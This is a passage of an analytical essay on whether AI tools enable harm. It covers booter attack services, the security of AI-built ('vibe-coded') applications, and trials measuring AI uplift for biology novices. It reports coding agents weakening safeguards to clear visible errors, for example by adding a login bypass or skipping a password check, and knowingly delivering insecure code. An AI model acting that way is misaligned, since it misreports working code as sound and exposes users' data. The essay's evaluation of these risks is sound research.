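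Few booter customers are hardened criminals, and police believe that many are minors. Typical uses include throwing an opponent out of an online game and disrupting a school exam. BBC News' *Push to tackle online 'booter' services* describes an FBI study that also pointed to teenagers. Vu and colleagues logged visits to booter sites that police had seized and found that very few visitors had tried to hide their location. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, takes this as a sign of inexperience.

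The sellers are often young too. According to *Exploring the Provision of Online Booter Services*, the business provides "easy money" for the young men who run it, and Vu and colleagues note that many operators began as customers. This partly supports the police's fear, quoted by the University of Cambridge (2019), that rented attacks are a "gateway drug" to more serious cybercrime, but it doesn't show how many customers go further. One service, NightmareStresser, had more than 550,000 users, according to experts cited by Greig (2026) in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, and most of those users can't have become operators.

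Closing these services has reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2022 police seized the websites of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but recovered within about six weeks. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, though with far fewer visitors. A smaller round of seizures in May 2023 barely changed the number of attacks. US authorities seized one of NightmareStresser's web addresses in 2022 and seized the service again in September 2026.

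Search advertising was much cheaper and seems to have worked at least as well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements telling people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped. Other causes are possible, but if a warning was enough to put customers off, many of them can't have been very determined to attack anyone.

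### The argument from history

Spreadsheets and no-code platforms let many more people build software, and most of the harm that followed was accidental. Unskilled people who wanted to cause harm relied on kits and services made by someone more skilled. One reassuring argument about AI prototyping is that, because it is another tool that lets more people build, the harm it causes will also be mostly accidental, and unskilled attackers will still need skilled people to equip them.

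Spreadsheets certainly let more people build. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations. Attack kits mainly let more people use something harmful rather than build it. A teenager who rents an attack has built nothing, and de Wit did little more than choose the bait. The record therefore covers novices who could build almost anything except attacks, and others who launched attacks with almost no ability to build.

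Most of the spreadsheet cases, by number, were accidental. But booter attacks are deliberate, and there are hundreds of thousands of them a year. Nobody has measured the two on a common scale, so it is unproven that most of the harm from all these tools together was accidental. Even for spreadsheets, the small share of deliberate harm may be due less to people's good intentions than to the limits of the tool, since someone who wants to attack a stranger's computer would not normally use a spreadsheet.

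Among deliberate misuses, computer attacks largely depended on skilled suppliers, and Hughes and colleagues write that most cybercrime still relies on ready-made material. The fraudsters at Allfirst and Sellafield needed no kit because they understood the records they were falsifying. Not every supplier has to be especially skilled, either. Some small booters resell attacks from larger ones, so a few capable operators can supply many less capable ones.

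Whether AI will follow the pattern depends on why unskilled attackers relied on kits. AI removes an obstacle if they couldn't build anything themselves, but changes little if they just found kits more convenient, since renting an attack is cheap and quicker than building one. Forum discussions so far suggest that convenience was the reason, because low-skill offenders still prefer ready-made scripts to vibe coding.

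But sellers only make kits for attacks that many people want. The warehouse clerk who wants to wipe one company's stock records won't find a kit for that company's system, and may not know how to adapt a general one. A coding agent could write a program for that system, though the clerk would still need access to the system. On this reasoning, AI would matter least for common attacks, for which cheap kits already exist, and most for unusual ones aimed at a particular workplace or person.

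#### Is a coding agent like a kit?

A coding agent combines a spreadsheet's range with an attack kit's ability to do damage. The generator De Wit used could make only the kind of worm its developer had planned for. Spreadsheet users can make things that nobody at Microsoft imagined, but very few of those things can damage a stranger's computer.

| Tool | Can users make something the supplier didn't plan? | Can it attack other people's systems? |
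|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Yes | Rarely |
| No-code platform | Within the limits of its blocks | Rarely |
| Worm generator | Hardly | Yes |
| Rented attack service | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, unless the model refuses |

The comparison with spreadsheets and no-code platforms holds up well for accidents. A coding agent is a general building tool whose users seldom check the result, and exposures from AI-built applications in 2025 and 2026 fit the pattern. Thorne and Collins expect AI to reduce some small slips but repeat other errors wherever people reuse the same generated formula. That would make AI's mistakes more like the Power Apps leak than the scattered typing errors of the 1990s, and an AI developer could prevent many of them at once by changing how its model behaves. Existing applications would keep their flaws until somebody repaired them.

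The comparison with kits is weaker for deliberate harm, and the differences could either hinder or help an attacker. Someone who writes a worm generator wants people to make worms. An AI company has good reasons to refuse such requests and ban the people who send them, so its agent may be less useful to an attacker than a kit. Open-weight models remove that safeguard. Police could at least seize a booter's website, even if it was back the next day, but they have no comparable way to recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

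Unlike an attack kit, a coding agent also helps the user when something fails. Hughes and colleagues describe how early customers struggled with the tools they had bought, and how attack services grew out of selling them assistance. An agent that reads its own error messages and tries again provides much of that assistance without a criminal seller. Attackers could therefore rely less on skilled suppliers even if their motives don't change.

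Perhaps the closest precedent is ordinary programming. Programmers have long been able to write new code for almost any purpose, including attacks, and hardly any of them attack anyone. That is encouraging if AI only gives everybody else the same ability. But their record isn't evidence against Schneier's argument that long training restrains people, because nearly all of them had to learn to program first. Software is also a poor guide to biology.

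## Harm without intent: unsafe applications built by employees

The employee who built the lunch order form can easily test whether it works by ordering a sandwich, ticking the box for a nut allergy and checking that the order arrives. This doesn't tell her whether a stranger could read everybody's allergies, because the form looks the same to her either way. To find out, she would have to try to misuse the form, and she would need to know how. A programmer could also read the code to see whether it checks who is requesting the data, but someone who can't read code has no way of noticing that this check is missing.

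*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports an audit of 200 live web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. The audit confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Missing safeguards were the most common problem. In 55% of cases, the code broke a security rule that the application needed but the user had never mentioned. Breaking such a rule often has no visible effect.

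Fixing a visible error can make an application less safe. About 8% of the vulnerabilities arose because an agent removed an error by weakening a safeguard. In one application, the agent responded to a login error by adding a way to bypass the login. In another, the agent postponed writing the password check and never returned to it, so the site accepted any registered email address. The owner could log in normally, but anyone who knew the owner's email address could also log in.

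*Vibe Coding*, which analysed recorded sessions of people programming with AI, found that they come to trust the tools as the results keep working, and risk trusting them too much if they lack the expertise to spot bad code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), which drew on 101 informal sources, found that builders without software experience often skipped testing or left it to the AI. Security also doesn't seem to be users' main concern. When *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) asked 162 users what would make AI-written code easier and safer to use, they mentioned reliability most often, and safety and privacy least.

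### Four recurring failures

The simplest failure is an application that is public by default. An employee publishes it to share it with a few colleagues, and anyone on the internet can open it. The employee has made no mistake in the design and may never have seen the visibility setting.

A missing access check is harder to spot, because the application may well have a login page. The login confirms who the visitor is, but the application must also check what that visitor may see. Without this second check, any employee who logs in to the holiday request system could read everyone else's requests. Deng and colleagues found access control failures in 64% of the applications they audited, more than any other type of flaw.

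An application uses credentials, which are passwords or keys, to reach a database or another service. Credentials are exposed when they are left where outsiders can find them, such as in the part of the application that every visitor's browser downloads or in code the builder has posted publicly. Backup files can leak in the same way. In one of the audited projects, the agent saved copies of the database in the project folder, assuming the user would keep them private. The user published the whole folder, including people's names and email addresses.

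Excessive permissions make the other failures worse. The lunch form only needs to add orders to one list. If its key also allows reading and deleting everything else in the database, anyone who obtains a leaked key can do the same.

### What RedAccess and Escape found

In May 2026 the Israeli security company RedAccess said it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, which are services for building or publishing applications. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports that about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. RedAccess found the assets while researching "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) describes them as "applications and other assets", so not all of them were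 applications.

The magazine WIRED reported a different count from the same research. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, WIRED reported that just over 5,000 applications had practically no access controls and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data, which would be about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets. Neither percentage is a good guide to the share among tools that employees build for internal use. That share could be much higher, because the 380,000 assets presumably include many ordinary websites meant to be public.

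Journalists checked some of the cases. Axios confirmed several exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer service conversations. eWeek's *Thousands of AI 'Vibe Coding' Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* (2026) reports that WIRED saw what appeared to be hospital work assignments, sales records and chatbot logs with customers' contact details. These checks establish that serious leaks exist, but not that there are 5,000 of them. RedAccess's examples also vary in gravity, from a hospital application with summaries of doctors' conversations with patients to a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium.

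The security company Escape had done a similar search in October 2025. Its *Methodology* describes gathering about 5,600 public applications from launch directories, an index of internet-connected systems and Reddit posts, and scanning them automatically. Escape reported more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as passwords and keys, and 175 exposures of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. Visitors could reach most of the serious weaknesses without logging in.

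One application can have several vulnerabilities, so the share of applications that were vulnerable may be lower than 36%. Most of the sample came from Lovable, and the search favoured applications that people were actively promoting. Escape avoided intrusive tests and left out sites it could identify as educational or health-related, so it probably missed many flaws.

Both companies sell security services, and Escape used its own commercial scanner, so they have a financial interest in making the problem look large. The leaks can still be real, but this interest is a reason to give more weight to independent studies.

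### Do professionals do any better?

Deng and colleagues (from Microsoft, the National University of Singapore and independent researchers) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 applications they examined. They rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Their figure is much higher than RedAccess's because they counted any exploitable flaw, including those they could find only by reading the code, while RedAccess counted data that was already publicly accessible.

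Neither figure shows whether professional software is safer. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that collects test results on web applications, reports failures of access control in about 4% of applications, compared with 64% in the audit. But Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the methods differ. Someone who spends hours searching an application for flaws will find more than someone who runs a quick automated test.

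Many of the alarming figures about AI-written code have no human comparison, so they don't show whether professionals would have done better or worse on the same tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that over 70% of the working code that agents produced in its tests was exploitable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found weaknesses in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

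Two controlled trials include people working without AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, another the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers scored each working submission from 0 to 5 for avoiding five common weaknesses. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with no effect or a modest benefit.

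Gemini seemed to help with some weaknesses much more than others. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with it. But around 95% of each group failed to stop other websites from triggering actions in a user's name. More experienced programmers wrote safer code, which suggests that people who can't program at all would do worse. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it.

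The other trial found that AI helped developers write working programs, but not secure ones. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two security-related tasks, one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. On the harder task, 10 of 22 developers produced a working program without Copilot, and 20 of 22 did with it. No program on either task was fully secure, though the developers knew that the researchers would judge security. Most developers believed their programs were secure, and only two deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot.

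Larger comparisons of existing code are less favourable to AI. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions (small units of a program) with AI versions of the same functions. In Python and Java, automated checks found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions, but in C the human versions had more high-severity problems. IBM cites a study in which AI-assisted changes to open-source projects had 2.74 times as many security issues as human ones. It also cites a report by the security company GitGuardian that changes made with Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often.

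These comparisons may not be fair to the AI. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, object that an earlier study using the same method as Improta and colleagues gave the AI a different task from the human's. The AI saw only a short description of each function, whereas the original programmer presumably knew the whole project. The open-source figures have a different weakness, because people may use AI for different kinds of changes than they write themselves. Egli and Balebako conclude that research findings conflict on whether humans or AI write safer code.

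*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that humans introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample of real projects. This figure is a share of vulnerabilities, not a failure rate, so it doesn't show that AI code is safer. If humans had written 90% of the code and introduced 75% of the vulnerabilities, their code would have had fewer vulnerabilities per line than the AI's.

The trials give little reason to think that AI makes a programmer's code much less secure. They used older models, including GPT-4o in the Copilot trial, and security may have improved since. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), by Invicti, another security vendor, analyzed over 20,000 generated applications and found that security was improving. But none of these studies compares an employee who can't program with a professional team that reviews its work. Half of the applications in Deng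 and colleagues' collection had all their recorded changes within about eight days, which leaves little time for review. Unreviewed applications by non-programmers seem likely to fail more often than professional ones, though nobody has measured by how much.

### More failures per application, or more applications

The number of unsafe applications can rise even if the share that are unsafe does not. In the harder task, the number of working but insecure programs rose from 10 to 20 with Copilot, simply because more developers finished.

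Suppose a company's software department releases 20 applications a year, and 5% of them, or one a year, expose somebody's data. The company then gives all its employees AI tools, and they build another 400 applications.

| Failure rate of employees' applications | Unsafe applications among 400 |
|---|---|
| Half the department's rate (2.5%) | 10 |
| The same rate (5%) | 20 |
| Twice the department's rate (10%) | 40 |

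Even if employees' applications are half as likely to be unsafe as the department's, they add ten unsafe applications to the department's one. To add only one, employees would need an unsafe rate of 0.25%, a twentieth of the department's. The increase in the number of people building applications therefore matters more than whether AI code is a little better or worse than human code.

The net increase would be smaller if some of the 400 applications replaced something just as likely to leak data, such as a spreadsheet of staff medical details that employees used to email each other. Twenty leaked lunch orders may also do less damage than one leak from the department's payroll system.

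People build so many applications that even a low rate of exposure can produce many leaks. Deng and colleagues note that Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, and about 11% of the applications they collected were live on the web. If 1.3% of the live ones exposed sensitive corporate data, that would be about 143 applications a day (100,000 × 0.11 × 0.013). With WIRED's lower count, it would be about 58. This is only a rough illustration, because the 11% comes from open-source projects and the 1.3% from assets on four different platforms.

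### Users' settings and platforms' defaults

The platforms' main reply to RedAccess was that users decide what to make public. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Axios that public applications being accessible is "expected behavior" and that users can change their privacy settings "with a single click". Base44 said a public application is no more evidence of a breach than a public webpage, and that the owners of two of the supposedly exposed applications had deliberately made them public. Netlify did not respond.

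Lovable and Base44 also complained that RedAccess had not given them the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Masad said it gave Replit only 24 hours' notice before going to the press. In his full reply, he offered to make the affected applications private if RedAccess sent a list of users.

The platforms are partly right, because a service for publishing websites can't treat every public page as a mistake, and only the builder knows whether a list of names is a guest list or a patient list. A builder who understands the setting and chooses "public" is responsible for what happens.

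But many builders didn't understand the setting, and some had little choice. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that projects on the free plan used to be public by default and that users had to pay to make them private. Other people could read a public project's code and the user's entire conversation with the AI, but many users thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished website. Lovable made new projects private by default for business customers in May 2025 and for everyone else that November. An employee who had signed up for a free account without telling anyone therefore went without this protection for months longer than a colleague on the company's account. The change did not affect who could visit the finished website, which a separate setting controls.

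Replit (2026) did not let free accounts create private applications until January 2026, and publishing one privately still required one of its more expensive plans. On 8 May, the day after the press reported Masad's remark about a single click, Replit extended private publishing to all its plans. A competitor, Taskade (2026), had made new applications "Secret" by default in January, so platforms can evidently choose a safer default and still let people publish.

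Defaults have a large effect because most builders never change them. When Microsoft left a permission setting off by default in Power Apps, even some of its own teams missed it. Dor Zvi, RedAccess's chief executive, doubts that anyone can teach the whole world about security, and told Axios that his own mother builds applications with Lovable. A private default would protect her without her having to learn anything, and people who want a public site would need only one extra click.

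Making applications private by default does much less about missing access checks, because these remain a problem among the people the builder lets in. Here too, the platform or the agent's developer is better placed to act than the user. Deng and colleagues traced only 0.8% of the vulnerabilities to insecure instructions from users. The true share may be higher, because they could count such instructions only when a record survived in the project. A further 6% arose because the user skipped a security step that the agent had left to them.

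Small changes to the wording of a request can greatly affect how often an agent produces insecure code. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations that had led to 70 of the vulnerabilities and had an agent repeat each task. With a short, non-expert request, the vulnerability reappeared in 26% of runs. Adding that the result should be "ready for production" cut this to 11%. With a more detailed request that included technical instructions, the rate was 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. A stronger model did no better than the standard one. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

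In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), two coding agents each built 100 applications with a standard paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and 100 without it. Automated scanners reported about a third fewer security problems per application with the paragraph. The paragraph also led the agents to use roughly twice as many ready-made components written by other people. Some of those components had known serious flaws, so somebody has to keep them up to date.

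An employee who doesn't know that such a paragraph exists won't add it, but a platform could add it to every request automatically. The case for holding platforms responsible for their defaults is therefore stronger than the case for relying on users, at least for builders who can't read code. Employers can add their own controls, but not to applications they don't know about.

Platforms also need to maintain good defaults. Lovable used to let any logged-in user with a link read the code and conversations of public projects. It removed that access in 2025 but accidentally restored it in February 2026. Outside researchers reported the problem from 22 February onwards, but the contractor handling the reports closed them because Lovable's outdated instructions described the access as intentional. Lovable fixed the problem on 20 April, within two hours of a researcher's public complaint.

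## Knowledge and hands-on skill: the biology trials

A coding agent can test and correct its own work within seconds, but in a biology laboratory a person has to carry out each attempt by hand and may wait days to learn that it failed, with no error message to explain why. If a lack of hands-on skill is what stops untrained people from making something dangerous in the laboratory, giving everyone expert knowledge through AI would change little. Researchers have tested this on several hundred people and disagree about what the results mean.

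### Tacit knowledge and de-skilling

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes three forms of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that someone could write down but nobody has, such as which of a laboratory's fridges runs warm. The second is bodily skill, such as a steady hand for measuring out a tiny drop of liquid, which people learn only by doing. The third is collective, and develops when specialists from different fields work together. *Tacit Knowledge*, an online essay from Second Thoughts, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, because beginners learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

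The de-skilling thesis is that better tools let amateurs do work that used to need an expert. It became prominent with synthetic biology, a field whose founders wanted to engineer living things from standard parts. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They considered the need for such knowledge one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

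Jefferson and colleagues thought that such warnings treated the field's ambitions as results it had already achieved. Professional laboratories were still struggling to make the standard parts work, and a part that worked in one laboratory could fail in another. Undergraduate teams in an annual competition to engineer living cells relied heavily on senior scientists, and the biology students did most of the laboratory work. One student from another field had hoped to learn laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks for lack of time. Amateurs in community laboratories had trouble moving small amounts of liquid accurately, a skill that more experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn.

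Jefferson and colleagues also argued that building with standard parts still takes skill. Manufacturers build aircraft systematically from well-understood parts, but that doesn't enable a member of the public to build one and fly passengers in it.

These objections predate chatbots. The tools that worried people in 2014 supplied parts and information. A chatbot can also answer questions when something goes wrong, which is much of what the student teams got from senior scientists. AI could plausibly pass on tips that someone once mentioned in a forum or thesis, and perhaps stand in for some missing colleagues, but its users would still have to practise the techniques themselves.

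### The Active Site trial

The largest test of novices doing laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people spent eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

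A novice here meant someone with at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so a typical payroll clerk would start with less knowledge than a typical participant.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology answers. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions and no human help. They had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

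Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gap in growing cells comes close: chance alone would produce one at least as large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant (80% with AI against 62.5% without), but excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

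### What nine finishers can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be between about 1.6% and 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

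Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. In fact, only 6.6% succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters and experts to predict the result, and their median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer finishers among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The 17 virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After learning the result, the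 forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, a step they had not planned in advance. The model produced the 1.4-fold estimate for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range and about an 85% chance that AI helps at all, so the best guess is a modest benefit, but there may be none.

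People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI. Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 of 17. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who completes an early step can go on to complete later ones too. With more than eight weeks, some of the people who made partial progress might have finished.

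The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so completing all the core tasks meant succeeding with both the DNA and the virus. If those two successes had been unrelated, only 2–3% of each group would have completed all the core tasks. The actual shares were about two to three times as high. Some novices were evidently much more capable or persistent than the rest, with or without AI, so the group average is a poor guide to what those few could do.

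### Larger gains on paper

AI helps novices far more when they only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and computing tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, typically did one computing task each, either with or without AI.

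Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This seems to be an odds ratio, because they also estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. The gain is large on either measure and too big to be explained by chance, though the written answers came from only ten people. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

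Yet novices with AI often did worse than the AI models alone. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, but they seem to have had trouble telling good ones from bad. When they felt completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

In one task, AI made no clear difference, with people scoring 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key information, so the result suggests that much of AI's value elsewhere came from finding the right information. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

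A person can answer questions correctly and still be unable to put together a workable plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model and some only a search engine, and experts rated the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. In biology, the model gave no "material uplift". A material gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan, so smaller gains could easily fail the test. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and Gupta and colleagues report that additional safeguards brought the model back below the threshold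 before wider release.

Earlier studies of written plans also found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two that tested models from 2023. An OpenAI evaluation of 100 people found at most a slight, non-significant gain, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

### The Los Alamos pilot

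A much smaller trial also put novices in a real laboratory. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never done laboratory bench work, and gave them a common, safe procedure that takes three days. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

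After a second attempt, the total with AI was four out of five. The paper gives the total without AI as three out of five, but its counts add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither total shows what people could have done alone.

The researchers' observations are more useful than the scores. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version they ended up using did not have this problem, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work down.

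### Why the bench results are weaker

In the Active Site trial, the largest gain with AI was on one of the most hands-on tasks, growing cells, which suggests that hands-on skill was not the main barrier. Growing cells takes sterile technique and an eye for whether the cells look healthy, and the researchers had expected people to find it hard to learn without a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it without AI, and the share was 14 points higher with AI. People did badly at assembling DNA, although they could do an important part of that task, choosing the right pieces, entirely at a computer.

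In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what went wrong. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials for this task, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

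The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% who succeeded without AI. The estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at the hands-on work. Still, some of these novices lacked correct knowledge that a better model could supply.

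Hands-on skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the physical movements. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

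Many participants also made limited use of the AI. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model spot a problem. However, people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is some evidence against the idea that participants used the AI too little to benefit, although those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use.

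Tests of AI models avoid several of these difficulties. Experts write the questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts, whereas a novice with a failed experiment may not know which facts are relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written questions much worse than newer models did. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can also waste a week's work, and the novice may never find out that the advice was to blame. By early 2025, one model could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, and the Active Site novices used that model, among others.

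SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and that expert tacit knowledge therefore matters less than many people think. The novices who taught themselves to grow cells are evidence for this view. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided. The trial also did not require participants to equip a laboratory or obtain materials, including any DNA that suppliers screen, as an attacker would have to.

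### Novices or experts?

Both laboratory trials studied novices, but trained people may get more out of AI because they are better at judging its answers. Chan and colleagues suggest this may apply even to people with only some university biology. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. These expectations come from reasoning about how people use AI, not from a trial, but they fit the trouble Zhang and colleagues' novices had recognising good answers.

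OpenAI's evaluation provides some direct evidence from written tasks completed by 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students. With AI, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 points for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic has reported larger gains for experts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports average scores of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans in that trial were not fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own models, and a better written plan doesn't guarantee better lab work.

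Whether novices or experts gain more depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study became about 3.5 times as accurate, but that was a rise of only 12 percentage points. The biologists in the Mythos trial improved by a factor of 1.7, or 27 points. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, but a large relative gain can still leave a low final score. The final score matters more for judging who can finish a dangerous project.

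Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI use by trained biologists doing laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

A test of AI agents suggests one way training could still matter. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked agents what to do next. The two best agents, both from 2026, met about 41% of the criteria for a good answer. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist is more likely than a novice to be able to give such a hint.

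A collaborator on the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls studies of experts essential but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could avoid this last problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

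Trials of novices remain the better guide to what happens when an employer gives AI to its whole workforce, because most employees have no laboratory training. But people with partial training may be the most informative group for finding out who becomes newly able to make something dangerous. In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience did not benefit noticeably more from AI when growing cells. However, nearly all the participants had too little experience for the trial to settle whether AI helps partly trained people more.

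### Trials with newer models

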